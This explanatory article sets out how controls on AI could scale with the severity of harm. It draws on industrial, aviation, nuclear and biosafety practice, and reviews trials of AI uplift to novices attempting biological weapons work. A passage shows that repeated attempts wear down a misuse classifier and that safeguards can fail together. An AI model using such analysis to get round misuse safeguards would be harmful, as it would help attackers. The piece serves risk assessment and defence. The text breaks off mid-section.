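# Matching AI safety oversight to the severity of harm, with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as the test case

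## What does it mean to match oversight to the severity of harm?

Matching oversight to the severity of harm means that controls on a technology should grow with the damage it could do. When an email spam filter fails, someone may miss an invoice or waste a few minutes. An AI system that gave an attacker working help with a biological weapon, or that fed a false alarm into a nuclear command post, could contribute to the deaths of thousands of people. Under this principle, those responsible for such a system owe the public tighter controls on who may use it and what it may do than a spam filter needs, and stronger evidence of safety before anyone relies on it.

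Regulators already apply a version of this approach. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for applications that carry higher risk, according to *Risk levels*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Spam filters and customer service chatbots face few rules or none. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, proposes that regulators also adjust requirements such as human oversight to how uncertain a risk is.

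The principle is hardest to apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because they could cause enormous harm but private groups have so far done little harm with them. A rule based only on severity would treat every chemistry question as a threat, but there would be almost nothing to regulate if only past harm counted.

### Probability and severity

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The AI Act defines it this way (European Commission, *Article 3*), and so does the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with expert advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two. The obvious method is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm, or average loss.

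In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) rejected the method of multiplying each scenario's probability by its consequence and adding up the results. They argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it happens. Risk is therefore the full list of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), giving each scenario with its probability and consequence. Reducing that list to a single number loses the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent small loss, because both can produce the same number.

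Imagine a hospital dosing tool whose errors kill one patient every year, and a system running a chemical plant that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an accident that kills a thousand neighbours. Both have an expected harm of one death a year, but many people would still regulate the plant more tightly. Paté-Cornell (2025) gives one reason in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. The average is enough for someone who cares only about average losses, but a risk-averse decision-maker puts more weight on the extremes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes a similar approach to major industrial sites. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. Fifty deaths at that frequency average one death a century, which would be very low for almost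 any other hazard.

Another reason is that a rare disaster provides little evidence of its likelihood before it happens. The dosing tool causes a small but steady number of deaths, so after ten years its owners know roughly how dangerous it is and can see whether a repair has worked. If the plant's annual chance of an accident is one in a thousand, the probability of ten years without one is about 99 percent. If the annual chance were ten times higher, that probability would still be about 90 percent. A clean record therefore barely distinguishes the two cases, and it would become informative only after an accident had killed a thousand people. Evidence about the plant has to come from analysis and testing beforehand, which is why the principle covers proof of safety as well as controls.

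Expected harm is still useful, and giving disasters extra weight has drawbacks. HSE records the argument that decisions based on worst cases systematically overestimate risk and achieve safety at disproportionate cost. With AI and biology, one drawback is that medicine can suffer. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, pointed out in the September 2026 Irish Times article *Artificial intelligence* that the information used to make a bioweapon can also be used to make an antidote or a vaccine.

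No mass-casualty attack with AI help has happened, so nobody can calculate the probabilities for AI and CBRN weapons from past cases. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the measured result of repeated trials, from probability, which they defined as a degree of confidence given what one knows. When data are scarce, only probability is available. They also added a category to their list for scenarios that no one has thought of yet, and insisted that it too should have a probability. Most of the numbers in the debate over AI and weapons are probabilities in this sense, and two well-informed people can hold quite different ones.

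### Two routes from AI to mass harm

AI can become involved with CBRN weapons in two ways. It may help a person make or use one, or an organisation may put it in a system that controls something already dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, a reactor or a high-containment laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) roughly follows this division. It covers chemical and biological weapons in their own sections and AI in nuclear decision-making separately.

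Helping someone make a weapon requires a person with bad intentions, but it does not require the AI system to malfunction. A correct, clear and detailed answer can do more harm than a poor one. Controls therefore focus on who is asking, what the system will discuss and what the person could have found elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues classify this danger as malicious use.

An AI inside a control system can cause harm without anyone intending it. It may misread a sensor or give a confident but wrong summary, and people act on the error or have no time to object. Bengio and colleagues treat such failures as malfunctions. They find that developers have reduced failure rates, but that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require. They add that AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, leave humans fewer chances to step in. The relevant controls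 are limits on what the AI may do, and people with the time and authority to overrule it.

Progress in AI affects these two dangers differently. A more capable model can give more help to someone who wants to cause harm. It may also make fewer errors in a control room, though its better record tempts people to give it more of the work. Both dangers can also arise in the same system, since AI agents can now operate biological software and laboratory equipment. Such an agent could help a malicious user, or make a harmful mistake while working for a careful one.

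### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and change. The company behind a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block an account or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once the files are public.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Suppose that 20 of 100 volunteers finish a laboratory task using only the internet, and 26 of another 100 finish it using the internet and an AI system. The uplift is six percentage points, which can't be worked out from the second group's result alone. Early sceptics relied on this definition when they argued that chatbots could only repeat what a search engine would find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological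 risk, answers in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that asking one question and getting a synthesis is very different from searching for each piece of information and probably failing. Both sides can be right about different people, because a trained virologist can do more without AI than a curious teenager can.

Uplift studies measure uplift directly by comparing people who have an AI system with people who do not. A related idea, marginal risk, is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. A company's decision to release a model can therefore look less dangerous because a competitor has already released something similar, even though total risk has gone up.

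A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Companies name and number their levels differently, but two matter most for CBRN weapons. At the lower threshold, AI significantly helps people with basic training to make known weapons, which mainly increases the number of people who could attempt such harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. At the upper threshold, AI enables new or far worse weapons, or replaces the rare experts needed to make them, which also increases the maximum possible harm.

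A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, from a model's refusal to answer to the locks on a data centre. Kaplan and Garrick compared crossing the ocean in a rowboat with crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The ocean is the same hazard in both cases, and the ship is the safeguard. More safeguards reduce the risk but never eliminate it, and the risk that remains is called residual risk.

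### The record of attacks by non-state groups

Both sides of the argument about AI and weapons appeal to the same history. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a database of CBRN events involving violent non-state actors (terrorists, insurgents, cults and similar groups) from 1990 to 2024, which a research consortium at the University of Maryland compiled from public sources. Of its 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the rest were plots that never got that far. Chemicals featured in 83.5 percent of the 284, and biological agents in only 28 of them. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has involved a toxin, a poison that does not spread from person to person.

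Over those 35 years, the attacks are known to have killed 546 people, or about 16 a year, and injured at least 5,845. The true figures are probably higher, because public information on 28 of the attacks is too limited to count the dead. Even so, the toll is very small for a class of weapons that governments treat in their planning as a threat to whole cities.

Two cases dominate the discussion. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 or 14 people, depending on the count, and injuring thousands. The group predicted the end of the world and, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism*, looked into chemical, biological and nuclear means of bringing it about. Transformer reports that a more competent attack might have killed hundreds and perhaps thousands. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five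 people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. US investigators attributed them to a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, which fits Binder's finding that sophisticated biological cases are extremely uncommon and involve insiders.

One reading of this history is that such attacks are inherently hard and few people want to carry them out, in which case AI advice changes little. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, while attacks remain extremely rare. Knowledge has spread for decades with no matching rise in violence. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that having the skill does not necessarily mean wanting to use it. People who do want to kill have easier options. Of 32 plots that Binder lists as abandoned,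 at least 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons. Equipment, controlled materials and delicate physical work remain obstacles whatever a chatbot can explain.

The rival reading is that a lack of skill has held attackers back. Binder finds that the groups and individuals in the data generally lack significant chemical or biological expertise, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures seem to have come from incompetence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that AI could give expertise to malicious but otherwise average people, and that among many such people "sooner or later one of them will do it". Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that models can already guide motivated users.

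Some invented numbers show why Amodei's argument has force. Suppose that among a billion adults, one in a million would commit mass murder with a disease and one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If AI raises the skilled share to one in 100, that number rises to ten, even though no one's motives have changed. But the calculation works only if AI can supply the skill in question and nothing else stands in the way, which the other side denies.

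The data do not show which of them is right. For 393 of the 541 individuals in a companion database, education is unknown. Among the other 148, more than two thirds had at least some university education, which is hard to reconcile with a picture of unskilled attackers, although reporters may be more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one. The same database contains 12 people, all with criminal rather than ideological motives, whose attacks killed five or more victims each and 203 in total. Only one is known to have had an advanced education. So people without much training can kill on a small scale. The dispute is over whether they could kill thousands, and the record holds almost no cases of any kind on that scale.

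The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the Financial Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that scientists have not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology. Three questions therefore need answers from other evidence. The first is how strict controls should be when the worst outcome is vast and its probability is a matter of judgement. The second is how dangerous AI systems are in practice when used by novices, experts or states. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND noted in the same article that no one can run a test in which a person actually builds a bioweapon. The third is how predictable an AI system is before people depend on it, given that its own developers often cannot foresee the particular ways in which it will fail.

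## How do older hazardous industries match controls to severity?

Chemical plants, airliners, nuclear reactors and laboratories that study dangerous microbes can all kill people who never agreed to take the risk, and their regulators have spent decades deciding how strict to be. Chemical plants and aircraft makers work to numerical limits on failure. Nuclear operators combine numerical limits with layers of protection, while microbiologists use four levels of precaution that don't involve failure rates.

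### Safety integrity levels

Suppose a vessel in a chemical plant can overheat and burst. The owner fits a shutdown system, separate from the ordinary controls, that senses the temperature and cuts off the supply. Engineers call this a safety function. The reliability it needs depends on what a burst would do, and many industries express that reliability on a scale from the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010).

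Safety integrity is the probability that a safety function performs satisfactorily under all stated conditions within a stated period, in the definition that the University of Edinburgh gives its students. The scale has four safety integrity levels, and itemis, an engineering software company, lists their bands:

| Level | Chance of failing on demand (functions in rare use) | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour (functions in frequent or constant use) |
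|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A shutdown system is idle most of the time, so the main concern is whether it works when a vessel overheats. A function that runs all the time, such as one that keeps a machine within a safe speed, can cause harm as soon as it fails, so engineers count its failures by the hour. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs puts the boundary between rare and frequent use at one demand a year.

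These figures cover random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks or a sensor that burns out. A mistake in the software or the specification is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. As itemis notes, nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to such a fault, so IEC 61508 also ties each level to requirements for how engineers develop the system. These development requirements matter more for AI than the failure figures, because a model's errors come mostly from what it learned, not from hardware failures.

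### Calculating how reliable a barrier must be

Say that the vessel starts to overheat 0.1 times a year, or once a decade on average, and that the tolerable frequency of a burst is two in a million a year. One independent barrier, perhaps a relief valve, cuts the risk a hundredfold. That leaves one burst every thousand years, which is still 500 times too many. The highest acceptable chance of failure for the next barrier, the shutdown system, is

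*p* = 0.000002 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.002

or 1 time in 500. That falls in the band for level 2.

The same vessel next to a town would kill ten times as many people if it burst. If the regulator responds by making the tolerable frequency ten times lower, the shutdown system may fail at most 1 time in 5,000, which is level 3. The vessel is no more likely to overheat there, so the stricter requirement comes entirely from the severity.

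The result is just as sensitive to the other inputs. If the vessel overheated once a year instead of once a decade, the original tolerable frequency would also require level 3. If it overheated once a century, a barrier that failed 1 time in 50 would be enough, which is level 1. An owner whose estimate of the starting frequency is off by a factor of ten will therefore get the level wrong by one. A chemical company can check its estimate against maintenance records, but people can reasonably disagree by far more than a factor of ten about how often someone will attempt to make a weapon with AI help.

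### Choosing the tolerable frequency

IEC 61508 lets each industry choose the level for a particular hazard, so the tolerable frequency must come from another source. For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators often use an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people. Both axes usually rise in powers of ten. An analyst draws the curve from the plant's list of possible accidents, then checks whether any part of the curve lies above a limit line.

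The slope of the limit line determines how much extra weight large disasters receive. Britain's HSE proposes a limit of one in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. If the limit falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, accidents that kill 500 or more may happen at most once in 50,000 years. Dutch planners have used a steeper line, on which the limit falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. Their guideline allows an accident that kills ten people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 at most once in a billion years. On a line that steep, the vessel beside the town would need a shutdown system that fails at most 1 time in 50,000, which is level 4.

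So the principle that controls should grow with severity doesn't determine how fast they should grow. Two countries can both accept it and still differ by a full safety integrity level for the same vessel, and the gap widens as the harm increases. For a disaster that kills a million people, extending the gentler line from HSE's figure would give a limit of one in 100 million years, while the Dutch line would give one in a million billion years. Nobody drew either line with such disasters in mind, and no evidence could show that an AI developer had met the Dutch limit.

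In British law, employers must keep reducing risk even below the limit, until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They may reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

As a rough example, suppose an accident that would kill 500 people is expected once in 100,000 years, and an extra barrier would halve that frequency. Over a plant's 30-year life, the barrier would prevent an average of 0.075 deaths. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £150,000. The owner would have to fit the barrier even if it cost several times that much, but could probably refuse if it cost £50 million. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer that had met the minimum safeguards for a given level of danger would still have to add the next safeguard or explain why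 it had rejected it.

### Aviation's one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows failures on airliners less often the more severe their effects. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, sorts failures into five classes. A failure with no effect on safety has no limit. A minor failure, which might give the crew slightly more work, may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a major failure, which may injure people, and once in 10 million for a hazardous failure, which may kill a small number. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

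No programme of test flights could confirm that a failure occurs only once per billion flight hours, because a billion hours is more than 110,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours, so a failure with that rate would have roughly a 9 percent chance of ever happening to the fleet.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from fairly rough reasoning about Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. They decided that such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible cause was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion flight hours. The FAA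 has kept the value because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service, so the target's authority now rests more on that record than on the original reasoning.

In addition to the number, the FAA requires manufacturers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. It allows only narrow exceptions. A design that survives the loss of any one part also gives some protection against mistakes in the calculation.

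The scheme also depends on someone rating the severity correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software that could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. The company rated an unwanted activation below catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond in time. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

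The aviation scale stops at the loss of an aircraft. For the FAA, "multiple fatalities" means two or more, so a failure that kills two people and one that kills 400 belong to the same class. That makes sense in aviation, where the worst system failure usually destroys one plane. An AI scale that copied the FAA's would put an accident in one hospital ward in the same class as a pandemic.

### The graded approach and defence in depth

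The nuclear industry calls the principle of matching controls to severity the graded approach. For safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as matching the strictness of controls, as far as practicable, to the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control. Its definition for security is that measures should be proportionate to the potential consequences of a malicious act.

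The security definition leaves out likelihood. An owner can estimate how often a pump will fail, but a saboteur chooses when to act and looks for the weakest point. Nuclear sites therefore plan their defences around a design basis threat, a description of the attackers they must be able to stop. They test those defences in force-on-force exercises, in which trained staff play the attackers. The result shows whether the guards stopped that team on that day, but it doesn't give a yearly probability of a successful attack.

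Defence in depth means placing several protections one behind another, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. The IAEA describes five levels for a reactor. Operators first try to prevent failures and abnormal operation, then to detect any deviation and correct it before it becomes an accident. If an accident begins, safety systems should prevent damage to the reactor core and return the plant to a safe state. The fourth level should limit a severe accident and prevent a large release of radioactive material. The fifth is emergency plans, including evacuation, to reduce the harm if a release happens.

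The failure probabilities of separate layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. In the first vessel example, the two barriers together should let through 1 event in 50,000. But if a power cut disables both of them in 1 event in 1,000, a burst will happen about once in 10,000 years, which is 50 times the tolerable frequency. Making either barrier more reliable would hardly help if a power cut could still disable both. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. The IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, writing in 2024 about small modular reactors, concluded from experience that designers must fully consider whether the layers are independent enough.

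### Biosafety levels

Laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels. The main US manual on these levels is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. Level 1 is for well-understood microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and a teaching laboratory with a sink, a door and basic safe practices can meet it. Level 2 is for moderately hazardous microbes that cause human disease. It adds restricted access, specific training and enclosed cabinets for work that could put droplets in the air.

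Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in. Staff do all open work in cabinets and enter through two sets of self-closing doors, and air flows into the laboratory from the corridor. Level 4 is for exotic microbes that are often fatal and usually have no vaccine or treatment. Its laboratories are isolated from other work areas, and staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply or handle everything inside sealed cabinets.

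To choose a biosafety level, a committee considers how the microbe spreads, how severe the illness is, whether treatment exists and what the researchers plan to do. The same microbe can require different precautions for a routine diagnostic test and for an experiment that produces large quantities of it. The committee does not have to calculate how often a level 3 laboratory will leak. Anthropic later borrowed the format of biosafety levels for its AI Safety Levels.

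### Which assumptions hold for AI?

The vessel calculation assumes that engineers know the hazards and can measure failure rates, that the barriers are independent, and that no intelligent adversary is trying to get past them. How many of these assumptions hold depends on whether the AI is running something dangerous itself or advising a person who is running it.

When an AI system helps to run a plant, the hazards are mostly familiar, because a vessel can burst in the same ways whoever controls it. Accidents can also happen without an attack, although the owner still has to guard against intruders. Failure rates and the independence of protections are harder to establish. *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report by IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), explains why. Engineers normally specify what safety software should do and test it against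 that specification. In machine learning, training data takes the specification's place, so there is no list of intended behaviours to check. Engineers also like to test each protection separately, but training data added to fix one problem can change how the model handles another. A model can also become less accurate as conditions change from those in its training data.

The same report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces risk sufficiently. Deep learning models, the family that includes today's chatbots, are more likely to fall into Class II or III. ISO and IEC still allow their use near dangerous equipment if engineers separate the AI well enough that it cannot affect the safety function. The existing standards then still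 apply, and a conventional shutdown system can protect the vessel from a bad AI decision.

IEC is about to write these classes into its main standard. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the edition should appear in early 2027. The draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers Class I software, and Class II software that meets further requirements. For Class III, engineers can apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs the software but not to the software itself. The most capable models may therefore be unable to receive a safety integrity level under the new edition.

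Misuse breaks more of the assumptions. The broad hazards are known, at least for existing types of weapon, but nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model. A developer can measure how often a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, misses dangerous ones in a test set. That rate holds only for requests like those in the test, and an attacker can write different ones. The independence of these safeguards is also doubtful. If a model and its classifier learned from similar data, a request that gets past one may be more likely to get past the other. Similarly, ISO and IEC say that testing by comparing two models built from the same data is likely to miss gaps in that data.

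The most serious problem with this arithmetic is that an adversary can keep trying. Suppose that a safeguard fails on 1 dangerous request in 500. Against a single attempt, it looks like a respectable level 2 barrier. But someone who makes 500 separate attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, and whatever worked may work again. If the company bans the user after five attempts, the chance falls to about 1 percent, as long as the user can't simply open another account. Monitoring and identity checks may therefore do more good than a modest improvement in the safeguard itself, but a calculation based on single failures would not show this.

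BSI's draft standard treats attacks differently from accidents. It requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but it does not cover precautions against those acts, for which it refers readers to separate security standards.

### Matching severity without failure rates

Defenders of severity-based rules for AI reply that such rules don't need exact failure rates. Committees have assigned biosafety levels without them for decades, and nuclear security planners start with the consequences of an attack, then test the guards. On this view, an AI developer could similarly judge how much harm a model's abilities would make possible, apply a fixed set of protections, and pay skilled people to try to defeat them.

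Even in industries that rely on numerical risk estimates, regulators have evidently been willing to demand strict controls where they could not measure the risk. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify flight crew errors, and it exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much to calculate. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. IEC 61508 handles software faults through the quality of the development process.

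The reply is weaker on how anyone would know that the controls are strict enough. Biosafety committees have long experience with most of the microbes they regulate, and stored microbes do not gain new abilities every few months, as AI models can. Biosafety committees can also learn from accidents. In 2003 and 2004, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS, and the Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed one person. Investigators traced the infections to poor practice, which gave other laboratories specific problems to correct. AI developers have no comparable record for weapons misuse, and the first case could be catastrophic.

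When manufacturers have little data on a new system and cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA tells them to build extra caution into the analysis or the design, and allows them to relax it later using evidence from service. An AI developer could likewise start with wide safety margins and restricted access. Deciding when to relax them would be difficult, because years without an attack would show little about whether the margins had been necessary.

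## Does AI help people without training to make biological weapons?

Two trials published in February 2026 provide most of the evidence. In one, AI models from mid-2025 helped beginners a great deal with written biology questions. In the other, models of the same generation made little difference to how many beginners could complete a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Models have improved a lot since then, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of newer ones.

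The lower threshold concerns people with only basic training, so trials like these come closest to testing directly whether a model has reached it.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

Dario Amodei argues that AI could give malicious people the expertise they lack, which assumes that a model can teach it. A model can explain a method at whatever level the user needs, suggest why an experiment failed and keep answering questions for weeks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people with little experience can now do work that once required years of training, such as designing experiments and working out what went wrong, and that AI may be lowering one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

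The usual objection is that laboratory skill is largely tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Cells and microbes react to small differences in handling, so two people can follow the same instructions and get different results. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that these skills come from hands-on mentorship, which reading cannot replace. History gives the objection some support, since even well-funded state weapons programmes have rarely achieved what their planners expected.

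The strength of the objection depends on what tacit knowledge includes. A chatbot can't give a beginner manual skill, but it may be able to explain which step usually goes wrong, or tell from a photograph whether the cells are healthy. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already partly eroded the barrier. A video, for example, can show a technique that a written method only names.

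The two views lead to different predictions. If AI supplies the missing skill, beginners with AI should do better than beginners with only the internet, both on written tasks and in laboratory work. If the skill is mostly physical, AI should help them with written tasks but hardly at all in the laboratory.

### Trials of written plans

The early trials assessed written plans and answers, not laboratory work. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND compared attack plans written with and without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the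 models they tested are far out of date.

Anthropic later reported larger effects. In its plan-writing trials, participants with an AI model scored 1.82 and 1.97 times as high as participants with only the internet. Both results fell just below the ratio of 2 that the company treats as a signal of concern. The participants behind the 1.97 figure had doctorate-level training, so that result is weaker evidence about beginners. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices showed notable uplift and contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

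A ratio of 2 is hard to translate into the chance of a successful attack. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps and the writer gets each one right independently of the others. If the share of correct steps doubles from 20 to 40 percent, the chance of a flawless plan is still only about 1 in 10,000. If it doubles from 40 to 80 percent, the chance rises to about 1 in 9. The ratio is 2 in both cases, so a developer also needs to know how good the better plans are. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that even its highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Zhang and colleagues also note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. In a study that small, chance alone could easily move a result from one side of 2 to the other.

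A more recent trial had very uneven results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November with its open-weight model Beam, describes the trial. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total.

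Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it compares the two models without measuring how much either one helps beyond the internet alone. The single high score deserves more attention than the medians of zero, because an attack needs only one person who succeeds. With ten people in each group, nobody can tell whether that score was due to the model or the person.

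### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Testing a model is much faster than running a trial with people, and the best-known test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to SecureBio, which created it, the test has 322 questions about practical virology lab work, some with images, and focuses on why experiments fail. It covers methods that could be misused but leaves out openly hazardous material.

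Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about 3 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask colleagues.

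In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the experts. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores of 56.4 percent for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and 52 percent for Beam. These scores can't be compared with SecureBio's because they come from a different set of questions, so they don't show that GLM-5.2 knows more virology than GPT-5.5. SecureBio used the full test, including the images. Reflection took a revised version with 279 questions and used only the 107 that need no images, on which experts score 21.1 percent. On both sets of questions, the best model scores more than twice as high as the experts.

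A high VCT score therefore shows that a model can answer difficult practical questions when an expert has written them clearly, but not whether a beginner would know what to ask or could put the answer into practice.

### Beginners with AI on written tests

Zhang and colleagues tested how well beginners perform biology tasks when they can use AI models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them tasks from eight sets of questions and computer exercises, including the VCT. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The others could use the internet with its AI features turned off. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

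On the VCT, beginners without AI scored 5.1 percent, which isn't much better than guessing. With AI they scored 27.7 percent, ahead of the experts' 22.2 percent. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, AI raised beginners' score from 10.4 to 41.3 percent, while experts scored 31 percent. On a test of general molecular biology, experts scored 32.5 percent, ahead of the 25.3 percent for beginners with AI.

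Across all the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, adjusted accuracy slightly more than tripled, from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with AI. This is a large effect. The odds ratio is 4.16, and its 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) is 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this ratio as meaning that people with AI were right 4.16 times as often. Odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so an odds ratio is not a ratio of accuracy rates.

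AI did not help on one of the eight sets, a long virology design exercise. Participants with AI scored 53 percent and those without scored 58, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other sets would come from helping people find the right information. The exercise also had technical faults, including an instruction the organisers accidentally omitted, so it is weak evidence on its own.

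The models often did better alone than people did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent on its own, almost twice the score of beginners using AI. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and that participants with AI were overconfident. When these participants said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time.

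The trial's results depend heavily on ten people from non-science backgrounds, who provided all the answers to the six written tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Some of them already had experience in testing language models. When a model can answer a question by itself, the trial partly measures whether people copy the answer. It supports the claim that AI gives beginners access to expert knowledge, but it can't test the tacit-knowledge objection, because participants didn't have to use any equipment.

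### Beginners with AI in the laboratory

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to test that objection in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet.

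On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, but its counts add up to two. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and say it was too small for statistically significant results.

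*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not representative of the general public.

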